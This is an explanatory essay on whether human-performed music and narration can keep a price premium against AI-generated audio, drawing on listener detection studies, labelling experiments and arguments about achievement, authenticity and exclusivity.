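# Will verified human performance keep a market premium against generative audio?

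## What the question asks and how a premium would show

Generative audio is music, singing or speech that an AI model produces from a text prompt or a voice sample. Suno and Udio, for example, turn a typed description into a song with vocals, and ElevenLabs sells synthetic voices for speech. By 2025 AI-generated songs had a mass audience. A band called the Velvet Sundown drew a million monthly listeners on Spotify before it described itself as a "synthetic music project". That November a song by Breaking Rust, an act whose music and image are both AI-made, reached number one on a Billboard country chart, according to DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025).

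If two recordings sound alike, buyers would pay more for one only because of what they believe about where the sound came from. That belief is worth money to people who sing, play or read aloud for a living only if buyers have grounds for it. The question is therefore about verified human performance, meaning a performance whose human origin is supported by something other than the seller's word, such as the singer's presence on a stage, a record attached to the file at delivery, detection software or an independent certifier.

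### Premium and discount

Two quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose researchers offer the same song to three groups of buyers and measure willingness to pay, the most each buyer would give for it. Buyers who know a person performed it would pay up to $10, those who know nothing about its origin up to $9, and those who know an AI made it up to $6.

The human premium is how much more people pay for a performance they know to be human than for the same or an equally good one they know to be AI-made. Here it is $4. The AI discount is how much less people pay for a recording when they know it is AI-made than when they have no information about its origin. Here it is $3. The remaining $1 is what credible proof of humanity would add for a singer who now sells without any, and it is the only one of the three figures that matters in deciding whether to pay for certification.

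The unlabelled price is also an unstable baseline, because it depends on how common buyers think AI songs are. Suppose uninformed buyers average the two known prices, weighted by the odds. A price of $9 then means they see a one-in-four chance that the song is AI-made (0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $6). If AI songs multiply until the odds are even, the unlabelled price drops to $8. The AI discount shrinks from $3 to $2 and the value of proof rises from $1 to $2, but the human premium stays at $4. Anyone who tracked only the discount would conclude that listeners were warming to AI music, even though their tastes had not changed. Real buyers surely don't average prices this precisely, but the prices should still move in the same directions.

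### Where a premium could show up

A premium would show most obviously in price, as a more expensive ticket, a higher fee for a human narrator, or a record that costs more than a comparable synthetic one.

A music subscription has no price per track. The subscriber pays the same each month whatever plays, so a preference for human music can show only as a larger share of listening, which affects how services divide royalties. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) gives the figures people usually cite as evidence of this preference. A third of new uploads are synthetic, yet they account for less than 0.5% of listening. Part of that gap must be an artefact, because the comparison sets new uploads against all listening, which includes decades of older human recordings. Platforms also skew the result. Deezer, for example, keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations.

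The last place a premium could show is in paid work, where a rising average price can badly mislead. Suppose clients in a town book 1,000 voice sessions a year, 900 of them at $100 and 100 with well-known voices at $1,100. The average session costs $200, and performers earn $200,000 in total. If AI takes all the $100 jobs, the average price of a human session rises from $200 to $1,100. But no performer is paid more per session, total earnings have fallen to $110,000, and most of the town's performers are out of work.

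A premium can reach performers only if listeners value human origin and can verify it, and sellers can charge for it. Listeners who care but cannot check will pay the unlabelled price for everything, human or not. Those who care and can check but have a flat-rate subscription have no way to pay the extra $4. Verification is the least familiar of these conditions. Economists call a product a credence good if it has a quality that buyers cannot check even after consuming it. Whether human origin is such a quality depends on how well people can recognize it by ear.

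### The 97% survey

The best-known evidence comes from a survey that the French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos. Between October 6 and 10, 2025, Ipsos played three tracks, two AI-generated and one human, to 9,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% of respondents failed the test. Of the respondents, 71% were surprised by the result and 52% felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell.

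The press took this to mean that almost nobody can hear the difference. Reuters's *Are you listening to bots?* reported that 97% of listeners cannot tell the two kinds of song apart, and in August 2026 BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* still reported that only 3% could.

Deezer's release does not define failing, but O'Brien reports in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge, that respondents failed unless they judged all three clips correctly. Someone guessing at random would have a 12.5% chance of passing (½ × ½ × ½). Since 87.5% of random guessers would fail, the 97% figure is much less dramatic than it sounds.

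If all 9,000 respondents had answered by tossing coins, about 1,125 (12.5%) would have passed. Only about 270 (3%) did. Luck cannot explain a gap that size, so something was steering people towards wrong answers.

Deezer's result may reflect a habit of assuming that music is human. A listener who can't hear the difference and calls each clip AI with probability p would pass with probability p² × (1 − p). If p is about 0.19, that is 3%, which matches Deezer's result.

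The other possibility is that these particular clips misled people. O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One of the ten got all three right, and 43% of the judgements were correct. Several found one song so obviously artificial that they suspected a trap and called it real. The clips were also an odd set. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer's release has no clip-by-clip scores, which would have helped show whether particular clips misled listeners. The survey sampled 9,000 listeners but only three songs, and a claim about AI music in general needs many more songs.

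The answers on labelling are easier to interpret. Of all respondents, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music and 69% thought it should earn lower payouts than human music. Among the 6,791 who use streaming services, 73% wanted to know when a service recommends such music, 45% would like to filter it out and 40% said they would skip it without listening. But 66% of the same group said they would listen to it at least once, out of curiosity. The last two figures add up to 106%, so some people must have said both, which suggests these opinions are not very firm. Deezer has a stake in the results because it markets itself as the service that tags AI music, and respondents did not have to spend any money to back up their answers.

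### Blind tests with more songs

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test. It used Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025, and human songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Listeners heard the songs in pairs, some chosen at random and others matched by software for the same genre and a closely similar sound. To screen out inattentive listeners, a final pair set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against an AI song whose lyrics said it was not human. After this check and another for songs that people already knew, 308 listeners remained.

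On random pairs, listeners who named one song as the AI one were right 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. On similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. Comparison seems to help most when little else differs between the songs, and the listeners' comments focused on the vocals. These rates somewhat overstate how well listeners did, because they leave out answers of "both", "neither" or "undecided". Only 57% of answers named a single song. If the rest are counted as wrong, about 34% of all answers were right.

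For the market the random pairs probably matter more. Nobody on a playlist hears a song next to its closest human match.

Training helps less than one might hope. In the Brazilian team's data, more than ten years of playing an instrument and prior knowledge of AI music each improved the odds of a right answer, but formal musical education did not. Consistent with this, *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* tested listeners with at least three years of conservatory-level training and found that they performed at chance on pieces from a generator built to imitate a personal style. They also misattributed most of the human pieces.

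*Melody or Machine* (2025) instead asked listeners which song in a blind pair sounded more realistic. It scored the answers with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. Songs from several AI models, including versions of Riffusion and Udio, rated higher than the human songs. "Realistic" is an ambiguous word for a song, but listeners who find AI songs more realistic probably can't use realism to pick out the human ones.

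On July 18, 2026, China's state broadcaster staged an AI gala in Shanghai at which one person and five AI singers performed in turn. 央视频's *眺望“AI在一起”的万千气象！《2026中国AI盛典》再次邀你“站在光里* (2026), an account from the broadcaster's own video platform, reports that only 9.76% of the audience picked out the person. A second account, 央视频's *在“魔盒”里打开“模都* (2026), puts the audience at 700. Random guessing would have given 16.7%. A general tendency to assume that singers are human cannot explain the shortfall, because everyone had to pick exactly one of the six. If the figure is right, the audience heard differences between the singers but misjudged which ones indicated a human. This is weak evidence about singing in general, because the show celebrated AI and the manner of its single human singer that night might account for the whole result. Still, it suggests that "indistinguishable" can be the wrong word,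 and that listeners who pay extra for whatever sounds more human might sometimes be paying for AI.

### Speech and narration

Commercial AI speech is close to parity with human speech. Spoken, a company that sells AI narration, released Edison Research's *U.S. Fiction Audiobook Consumers Rate Spoken Multi-Cast Higher Than Human Narration*. More than 1,000 American audiobook listeners heard either a professional narrator or an AI version with a separate voice for each character. Among those who heard the AI, 61% thought it was human, compared with 65% of those who heard the narrator. An experiment at the University of Vienna, *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, found only very small differences between listeners' ratings of AI voices and of professional actors reading literary audiobooks.

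Results for radio are similar. In May and June 2026 the research firm Crowd React Media played two short scripts to 1,326 weekly listeners without telling them whether the voice was human. For one script, 61% rated the AI version positively and 60% the human one, as Radio Online's *Study: Listeners Struggle to Spot AI Voiceovers* reported. The human reading had a clear lead only on a joke, which 33% of listeners found funny when a person read it and 26% when the AI did.

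Listeners' ability to spot AI voices varies a good deal with the voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 50 listeners separated human voices from generic AI ones with a sensitivity that corresponds to about 74% correct for an unbiased judge. Clones of particular people seem to be harder to detect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants took a clone for the same speaker as the original about 80% of the time, and judged correctly whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The lowest score is in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), whose participants got 37.5% of 16 scam-call clips right. The paper also found that they had roughly no ability to tell human and AI voices apart. That should produce a score near 50% on a balanced set of clips, so the 37.5% is probably due in part to the mix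 of clips or the scoring.

In the largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online listening game and made 35,532 judgements on real recordings and on clips from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services. The most worrying result for performers in any of these studies is that players recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in 2021.

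Müller and Choong conclude that people hear artefacts as well as ever and have simply grown more suspicious. But suspicion alone should have raised the share of fakes they caught, since people who say "fake" more often will catch more fakes. That share did not rise. More likely, the fakes improved and the extra suspicion only made up for it.

Either reading is bad news for human performers who sell without proof that their work is human. Players of that game mistook a genuine recording for a fake more than a third of the time. In the audiobook test, 35% of the people who heard a professional narrator did not identify the voice as human. Doubt on that scale pulls the price of unlabelled human work towards the price of AI audio, and the singer or narrator bears the loss.

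## Why people might value a performance for its human origin

Buyers often pay for facts they cannot see or hear in the product. A shirt that a footballer wore in a cup final costs more than an identical one from the club shop, and a collector who learns that the player never wore it will want a refund. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a paper on AI-generated art, reviews studies with a similar pattern, in which people rated the same paintings or music lower when they believed a machine had made them. It collects several explanations, including that people value the effort behind a work, a connection to its maker, and the experience and agency of a human mind.

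Anyone selling music needs to know why listeners value human performance, because a ticket, a signed record and a stream deliver different things. A stream can satisfy listeners who value a singer's skill, but not those who value being in the room with the singer.

### Achievement

The philosopher Denis Dutton gave the classic account in the essay *Artistic Crimes* (1979). Dutton imagines a listener marvelling at the speed and accuracy of a pianist on a new Liszt recording. A friend explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound has not changed, but the listener stops admiring the performance, and Dutton thought this reaction was correct. On Dutton's view, every work of art is partly a performance in which someone solves problems with limited means, and appreciating it includes judging how well they did. Like a forgery, the sped-up recording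 misrepresents what its maker achieved.

The argument readily applies to generative audio. A soprano needs years of training to sing a vocal run that a model can generate as easily as a single held note. Someone who admires the run as a feat is mistaken if a model produced it.

Formalists reply that only the sound matters. Clive Bell argued in *Art* (1914) that we need to bring nothing from life to appreciate a work of art. Alfred Lessing argued similarly in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that if critics found a painting beautiful before they learned who painted it, the discovery cannot have made it any uglier. A formalist can even explain the disappointment of Dutton's listener by saying that the listener had been admiring the pianist all along and that the music is as good as it ever was.

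If people pay to admire a pianist's skill, the premium exists, whether or not philosophers call that value aesthetic. A stronger objection is that listeners have kept buying records for decades despite spliced takes and pitch correction. Achievement probably matters most in music where difficulty is a large part of the attraction, such as concertos, opera or improvised jazz, and much less in a pop chorus.

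Surveys suggest that people like the idea of rewarding effort. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-generated counterpart. None of them had to pay, though, and effort isn't quite what Dutton had in mind, since a bad pianist can work hard for years. *Creative destruction* (2026) studied willingness to pay in an experimental market for games designed by people or by an AI. Buyers knew how much work went into production, which ordinarily raises what people will pay for human-made things. They still preferred the AI's games, even when the experimenters made it very clear that no human was involved. Games may be an unusually hard case for a human premium, because players seldom think about the designer when they follow the rules. Still, the result means that nobody can assume buyers value human achievement in every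 creative product.

### Contact with a particular person

A perfect copy of a painting looks like the original but sells for far less. *Art and Authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why. Participants read hypothetical scenarios about an original object and its duplicate. The scenarios differed in the type of object and in how the original and the duplicate were made. The results supported Dutton's idea that people treat an original as the record of a unique creative act. They also supported a role for contagion, the belief that something of a person passes into the things they touch, since physical contact with the artist added to an original's value.

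In *Physical Contact Influences How Much People Pay at Celebrity Auctions* (2014), Newman and Bloom then studied real sales from three estate auctions. Final bids were higher for objects that people expected a well-liked owner, such as John F. Kennedy, to have touched more. For a disliked owner, such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff, more expected contact went with lower bids. In a follow-up experiment, participants said they would pay substantially less for a liked celebrity's sweater if it were sterilized before delivery.

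A person who streams a song receives nothing the singer has touched. Fans might answer that a recording is still a physical trace of one particular throat, as a photograph is of a face. A digital replica, meaning a synthetic copy of an identifiable person's voice, would lack that trace even if it sounded identical. This seems right for fans of a singer they already know, but they value that particular singer rather than human origin in general. The Madoff result shows this limit, because there a human being's touch lowered the price. An unknown session vocalist on a background playlist would not benefit from the Kennedy effect. If contact is the source of the premium, famous performers will collect most of it.

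### Communication

Most songs are in the first person. A listener who takes a breakup song as somebody's account of a breakup responds partly as they would to a friend, wondering what happened and whether the singer means it. If a model produced the song from a one-line prompt, the words are still sad, but they don't express anyone's sadness. Similarly, a condolence letter means less to a recipient who discovers that software wrote it, however well chosen the sentences are.

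In *Someday we will all be artists* (2026), the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas describes falling for an album by the rock band Geese and then reading obsessively about the band. The riffs, the samples and above all the lyrics took on a different meaning, although the sound file had not changed.

The best experimental evidence that people value human origin comes from studies of writing, which is at least close to lyrics. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. Readers rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it, and a statistical analysis attributed the drop to the writing seeming less authentic. But lower ratings need not mean lower payments. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), 654 participants judged a short story labelled as human or AI-written, then said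 how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. They rated the AI-labelled story significantly lower but offered just as much for it. Even the 36% who said they valued human writing more did this.

The communication argument also has an internal problem, because singers regularly perform words they didn't write about things that never happened to them. Audiences know this and accept it, as when a healthy soprano sings the dying heroine of *La Traviata*. One reply is that singers mean something by how they sing, even when the words are someone else's. But if listeners only need somebody to mean the words, a songwriter can meet that need with a synthetic voice. A person who writes a lyric about their own divorce and has Suno sing it has surely communicated something, although the track counts as fully AI-generated because a machine supplied the main performance. The value of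 communication therefore protects writers better than hired singers, and it doesn't protect music that people play while they study and never hear as anyone's message.

### Uniqueness

In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (1936), the German critic Walter Benjamin used the word "aura" for what a work gains from existing in one place and having its own history. A good reproduction can look just like an altarpiece, but only the original has hung in that church, aged there and changed hands. Benjamin thought that mechanical reproduction made the aura wither. The idea of an original hardly applies to some arts. A photographer can make any number of prints from a negative, and Benjamin pointed out that it makes no sense to ask for the authentic one.

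Like a photograph, a streamed song has no single original for a listener to own. Every play is as genuine as any other, whether a person or an AI sang it. Uniqueness can therefore distinguish a human performance from an AI one only at a live event, and even there much depends on what audiences get from live presence.

Benjamin had mixed feelings about the loss of the aura, since reproduction also brings art to people who could never have travelled to see it. Copies can also draw people to the original. People queue to see the *Mona Lisa* largely because they have seen pictures of it, and recordings advertise concerts in a similar way.

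Benjamin also noticed that film studios made up for the lost aura by building up the star's personality off screen. Record labels have long done the same for singers. That defence is less reliable now that an AI act such as Breaking Rust can top a chart with a manufactured image.

### Exclusivity and status

Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), makes a more ambitious argument that starts from the economy as a whole. Suppose AI learns to produce most goods and services as well as people do, and far more cheaply. Prices fall and real incomes rise, so households can buy everything they bought before and have money left over. They will not spread that money evenly over the things they already buy. When farming mechanized, the share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% today. People did not eat less, but they spent their gains on other things. Imas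 relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

Imas argues that people's appetite for most commodities is limited, as it is for food, but that the desire for things other people want and cannot have is much harder to satisfy because it is comparative. When everyone gets richer, they go on competing for whatever is still scarce. Buyers see anything AI makes as endlessly reproducible, so on this account they spend the extra money on goods whose value includes the person who provides them. Imas calls this the relational sector and places live performers in it, along with nurses, therapists, teachers and bespoke tailors. These services also become relatively more expensive as automated goods get cheaper, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Imas does not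 claim that workers' overall share of income will hold up, and accepts that it may well shrink.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Kristof Madarász, 2023) provides the evidence for comparative desire. In its model, a good is worth your own taste for it plus α times how much more the keenest excluded person wants it than you do, where α measures how much you care about having what others can't. Suppose you would get $50 of enjoyment from a concert, the keenest person without a ticket would have got $90, and α is 0.5. The ticket is then worth $50 + 0.5 × $40 = $70 to you. It is worth $50 if everyone who wanted a ticket got one, or if the people without tickets wanted one less than you did.

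In one experiment, 118 participants each wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone whose maximum exceeded it bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by lying. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying. The median maximum was $2.50 without exclusion and $5 with it.

That result is the basis for the claim that exclusion roughly doubles willingness to pay, and it is the paper's most favorable figure. The mean rose by nearly 50%. In a later experiment, 100 people priced an art print knowing that a random 40 of them might lose the chance to buy it, and the median rose by 50%. In an essay describing what appears to be the same experiment, Imas reports that the median nearly doubled. In another experiment, 446 online participants learned how many of three other people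 might lose the chance to buy a print. Among participants who knew that the others wanted it at least as much as they did, the average bid rose about 19%, from $3.67 when one person was at risk to $4.35 when all three were. Among those who knew that the others wanted it less, exclusion had no significant effect. That contrast is good evidence for the mechanism. The effect is real, but sellers would probably see less than a doubling.

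None of these experiments compared a human maker with a machine. Excluding others raised the value of a T-shirt, but a label could also limit an AI album to fifty copies. So exclusivity favours human work only if buyers refuse to believe that AI work is exclusive.

In Imas's more recent experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints that the experimenters described as involving more or less AI. Being the only copy, as opposed to one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made work and 21% to the value of AI-generated work. If buyers valued ordinary human and AI prints equally, the sole copy of a human print would fetch 19% more than the sole copy of an AI one (1.44 ÷ 1.21). However, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described what is evidently the same experiment, with one print set against a run of 500, and said that the number of copies made no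 difference for AI. On the same assumption, that would make the gap 44%. In both accounts, being the only copy adds more value to human work, but the implied gap is more than twice as large in the interview. The essay gives no sample size or margin of error that might help to choose between them.

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, raised a serious objection to the wider argument in the same interview. An economist in Mongolia centuries ago who foresaw that machines would make horse-like transport, yogurt and yurts very cheap might have predicted that people would end up spending all their money on singers. Instead, people invented a huge range of other things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects AI to keep producing new things to want.

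Earlier in the interview, Imas argued that ballerinas and other performers are the wrong comparison. Imas has in mind someone like a doctor, who might hand over every task to machines except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. This may succeed as a defence of human work in general, but it offers musicians little support, because the relational sector could grow enormously with hardly any of the money going to music.

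The spending data that Imas cites don't settle this either. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, education and entertainment. But "entertainment" in that government survey includes televisions, toys and pets as well as concert tickets.

### What a copy can carry

The exclusivity experiments apply to a seat in a hall, a signed object, or a commission such as a couple's wedding song. They have almost no bearing on streamed recordings, whether a person or a model made them, because one person's stream doesn't stop anyone else from listening.

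Sellers can make recordings scarce with enough effort. In 2015 the Wu-Tang Clan sold the only copy of the album *Once Upon a Time in Shaolin* for a reported $2 million. Imas and Madarász open their paper with a remark by the musician Henry Rollins that scarce music "gives the collector a strange sense of superiority". But these buyers are paying for a scarce object, and most listening involves no physical object.

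A copied recording keeps all of the value that comes from achievement and communication. If a singer reached a high note unaided, that remains true of every copy, and if a songwriter meant a line, the ten-millionth listener can still hear it as meant. The copy keeps only a little of the value of contact, and only for fans who already care about a particular voice, but none of the value of uniqueness or exclusivity.

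Any value a recording gets from its human origin depends entirely on how it was made, and the blind tests suggest that most listeners can't tell that by ear. Concertgoers can at least see the singer, but people listening to a recording have to trust what they are told about its origin. The goods that gain the most value from exclusivity are also the ones whose human origin is easiest to check.

### The portrait painters

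Imas is optimistic about artists mainly because of the history of photography. When the daguerreotype, the first widely used kind of photograph, became public in 1839, people valued painters largely for faithful likenesses, which a camera could now produce in minutes. Painters turned to what the camera could not do, and Impressionism and much of modern art followed. Imas acknowledges that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods as clients switched to the cheaper product, but considers this loss outweighed by a much larger expansion.

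According to Benjamin's *Little History of Photography* (1931), photography really displaced the portrait miniature, a small painted likeness that people could carry with them. Most miniature painters became photographers, at first as a sideline and then full time. Benjamin dates this to 1840, which is surely too early because the process was only a year old, but the painters clearly did move into photography.

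So painting survived, but most of the people who had made a living from portraits did not benefit. Claude Monet, one of Imas's examples of the painters who flourished afterward, was born in 1840 and had no portrait trade to lose. In audio, the counterpart of the portrait miniature is work for clients who want a competent result and don't mind who supplies it, such as phone menus, training videos and background music. The narrators who do that work now would probably not benefit even if other human performers flourished.

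Photography also threatened painters less than generative audio threatens musicians in some respects. Nobody mistook an Impressionist canvas for a photograph, so painters never had to prove that they had painted it. Cameras also couldn't imitate painters' new styles, whereas a music model can learn a new style once enough recordings of it exist. A reader who commented on Imas's essay made the related point that photography automated representation, while AI also automates drafting, style and technical fluency. The reader expected more people to make art and fewer to win lasting recognition as artists. Imas writes that more people make a living as artists today than ever before, but gives no figures, and the world's population has grown about sevenfold since 1839.

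A stock-image market offers a closer comparison. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace that sold only human-made images until December 2022, when it began to admit AI-generated ones if sellers labelled them. They examined more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Unlike most music listeners, buyers there could see which works came from people. Goldberg still told the school that the risk of generative AI completely taking over such markets and squeezing people out is "a real policy concern".

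## What listeners pay and feel when told a recording is AI-made

Researchers can separate the value of human origin from the quality of the sound by playing one recording to two groups and telling each group something different about who made it. Any difference in the groups' ratings or the prices they offer must then come from what they believe. Psychologists and economists have tried this with pop songs, piano pieces, relaxation music and short stories, with seemingly contradictory results. Some found a clear penalty for AI, several found none, and in one experiment listeners felt better about songs labeled as AI. Many of the contradictions shrink when you consider the kind of music people heard and what the researchers compared.

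### A price for a song

Few of these experiments involve money. The main exception for music is *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), which reports three studies with German-speaking participants. The third, from 2024, had 1,248 participants who regularly listened to pop or electronic dance music. The researchers varied whether a person or an AI had made a song and, separately, whether the listener learned which. They asked how likely listeners were to play the song again and measured how much they would pay to hear it.

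Listeners generally couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. Those who weren't told a song's origin slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay the same for both. Those told that a song came from an AI were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. This AI discount can't be a judgement on the sound, because uninformed listeners didn't apply it.

The researchers' article for ProMarket, an outlet of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, gives the direction of the effect but not the amounts in euros or the method of payment. It is therefore good evidence that a discount exists, but it doesn't show whether the discount is 5% or 50%. Participants were also pricing something they rarely buy, since streaming subscribers don't pay per song.

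The design has four groups of songs (human or AI, disclosed or not), so it can in principle show how much more people pay for a human song once they know it is human. That increase is what proof of human performance is worth to a singer. The authors emphasize that people pay less for AI songs after disclosure, but listeners won't necessarily pay more for disclosed human songs if they already assume that a singer is a person.

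Friedrichsen and colleagues also argue that streaming services could lose income. Subscribers who often encounter songs labelled as AI-made might pay less for the service, which would shrink the royalty pool that all musicians share. This seems plausible, but participants in the experiment didn't price a subscription, and subscribers who dislike some of the catalogue can play the rest.

### Genre and voice

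The discount came mainly from the pop listeners. That fits the team's second study, in which 425 people rated AI-generated dance music, some of it with vocals. Knowing that an AI had made the music did not lower their ratings of individual songs or playlists.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews earlier experiments that found a similar split. In a 2023 series by Shank and colleagues, people liked classical excerpts less when they were attributed to an AI, but the attribution made no difference for electronic music. Shank and colleagues thought this was because electronic music already sounds like something a computer might make. Another team found a bias against AI tunes among people who play Irish folk music, a genre that prizes tradition.

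The German result is roughly what one would expect if listeners value a song as one person's message to another. Someone who never heard a dance track as a singer's personal message loses little on learning that software made it. But pop listeners may also differ from dance fans in age or in their general opinion of AI, so the result could reflect the audience as much as the music.

The lack of any effect for vocals is more surprising, because a voice is the most personal part of most recordings. But dance producers routinely chop, loop and pitch-shift vocals, so listeners may not have been picturing a singer. Nearly all the other music experiments that varied the label used instrumentals, so there is much less evidence about synthetic singing than the number of studies suggests.

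### Composers and performers

Many listeners imagine a story, such as a chase or a farewell, when they hear instrumental music. Wu and Holmes (2026) studied these imagined stories in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* They suspected that people imagine them less when they think no mind is behind the music.

In their first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute clips by composers including Beethoven, Ravel and Debussy. After each clip they reported whether they had imagined a story and how engaging it was, then guessed whether a person or a computer had composed the music. The more confident they were that a person had composed a clip, the more likely they were to have imagined a story. The causation could easily be reversed, since a vivid story might persuade a listener that the composer was human.

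The second study dealt with that problem by controlling what listeners were told about the composer. Wu and Holmes played eight piano clips to 300 new participants. People had composed four of them, and a program called AIVA had generated the other four using the human pieces as models. While each clip played, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", whether or not that was true. Participants imagined a story for 57% of the clips with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. Average engagement on a six-point scale was 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label. The actual composer made no significant difference.

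These effects are small and could be even smaller than they appear. Each participant saw both labels, so some must have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. Wu and Holmes had also run two smaller studies earlier, using a longer account of how an AI had produced the piece instead of a bare label. The results pointed the same way but were mostly not statistically significant. However, their exploratory analysis supports the idea that communication matters. Listeners perceived less intent to express something in music labeled as AI-made, and that impression strongly predicted whether they imagined a story.

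Wu and Holmes had software play every piece from a digital score, whoever composed it, so the labels could only change what people believed about the composition. Session pianists and backing singers sell their performance, which Wu and Holmes did not test.

Of the experiments that Stammer and colleagues review, the one by Ansani and colleagues is the most relevant to performers. Listeners heard identical piano performances and rated them more highly when they believed the pianist was human. Listeners' attitudes to AI affected this preference, but their musical expertise did not. Participants also reported musical differences that did not exist.

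A 2016 experiment by Pasquier and colleagues was close to the reverse. Musicians recorded string-quartet pieces, some by human composers and some by a computer, and telling listeners about the composer made no significant difference to their ratings. These two results suggest that audiences might forgive a machine composer more readily than a machine player, which would be good news for performers. But two experiments are limited evidence, and in 2016 few listeners had any reason to resent computer composers.

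### Before and after pressing play

Andrew Edelblum, who teaches marketing at the University of Dayton, and Joshua Poe, an undergraduate there, found that 88% of consumers say they prefer human-made music. But when people listened, that preference disappeared within 60 seconds, and they rated an AI-generated song as highly as the same song with a "human-made" label (University of Dayton, *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play*, 2026).

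Edelblum and Poe's paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, attributes this to music producing feelings directly, so an opinion about who made a song matters less once it is playing. A written text gives readers more to think about, so that opinion can influence them more. In their parallel test with poetry, the penalty for AI remained after people had read the poems.

In 2021 Tigre Moura and Maw reported a similar experimental result. People had negative attitudes to AI music and little intention of buying it, but knowing that a piece was AI-made did not change how they rated it. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes the most contrary result. In Singapore, 64 students heard AI-generated pop songs labeled as either human-made or AI-made, and reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy when the label was AI. The sample is too small to show that AI labels please people,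 but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong automatic aversion.

The human premium in recorded music seems to last beyond the first minute of listening. Edelblum and Poe found that listeners who enjoyed an AI song were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it by playing it again, exploring the artist or sharing it. Poe's explanation is that "they just don't want to be seen liking it". That explains why they are less willing to share a song, but not why they are less willing to replay it, since people can do that alone. Perhaps listeners only have to react to a song that is already playing, but to choose it again they have to think of it by name, which reminds them that it is AI-made.

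Whatever the reason, the German study also found that people were less inclined to listen again. This matters more than ratings to anyone who earns money from streams, because royalties depend on plays and most successful songs get theirs from returning listeners. But both findings rest on what listeners said they would do, and neither study counted their later plays.

### Compared with what?

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers make different comparisons. Some compare an AI label with a human label, which measures a premium for human work, and others compare it with no label, which measures a discount for AI work.

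In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague studied how people judge persuasive writing by humans, by generative AI and by combinations of the two. The study did not cover music. According to MIT Sloan, people who knew the source were biased in favour of human work but showed no aversion to AI work. If listeners judged songs the same way, the $4 gap in the $10 song example would be entirely a premium for musicians who could prove they were human, with no discount for AI. Labelling only AI songs would then not help human musicians, who would need certificates of their own.

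Friedrichsen and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AI label lowers the price of a song. An experiment with relaxation music suggests that both findings can be right. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, recruited 152 people online in September 2024 and played them four one-minute instrumentals, two meant to calm the listener and two to lift the mood. In each pair, Suno generated one track and a producer at Myndstream, a wellness music company, composed the other from the same brief. One group saw correct labels, a second saw swapped labels, and a third saw none and had to guess. Everyone then chose their preferred track from each pair. The table gives the share who preferred the AI track.

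| Pair | Correct labels | No labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 41% | 69% | 72% |
| Upbeat | 37% | 39% | 50% |

With the calm pair of tracks, listeners given no labels responded like those who thought the AI track was human, and telling listeners the truth cut its support by 28 points. This looks like a penalty for being AI-made. With the upbeat pair, listeners given no labels responded like those who knew the truth, and calling the AI track human raised its support by 11 points, which looks more like favouritism towards humans.

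The guesses of the group without labels explain the difference. For the calm pair, about three quarters of them thought the AI track was the human one, so labelling it human matched what most listeners already assumed. For the upbeat pair, 57% identified the tracks correctly. Whether a label seems to punish AI or reward humans therefore depends on what people assume without labels, and so does the price of unlabelled music.

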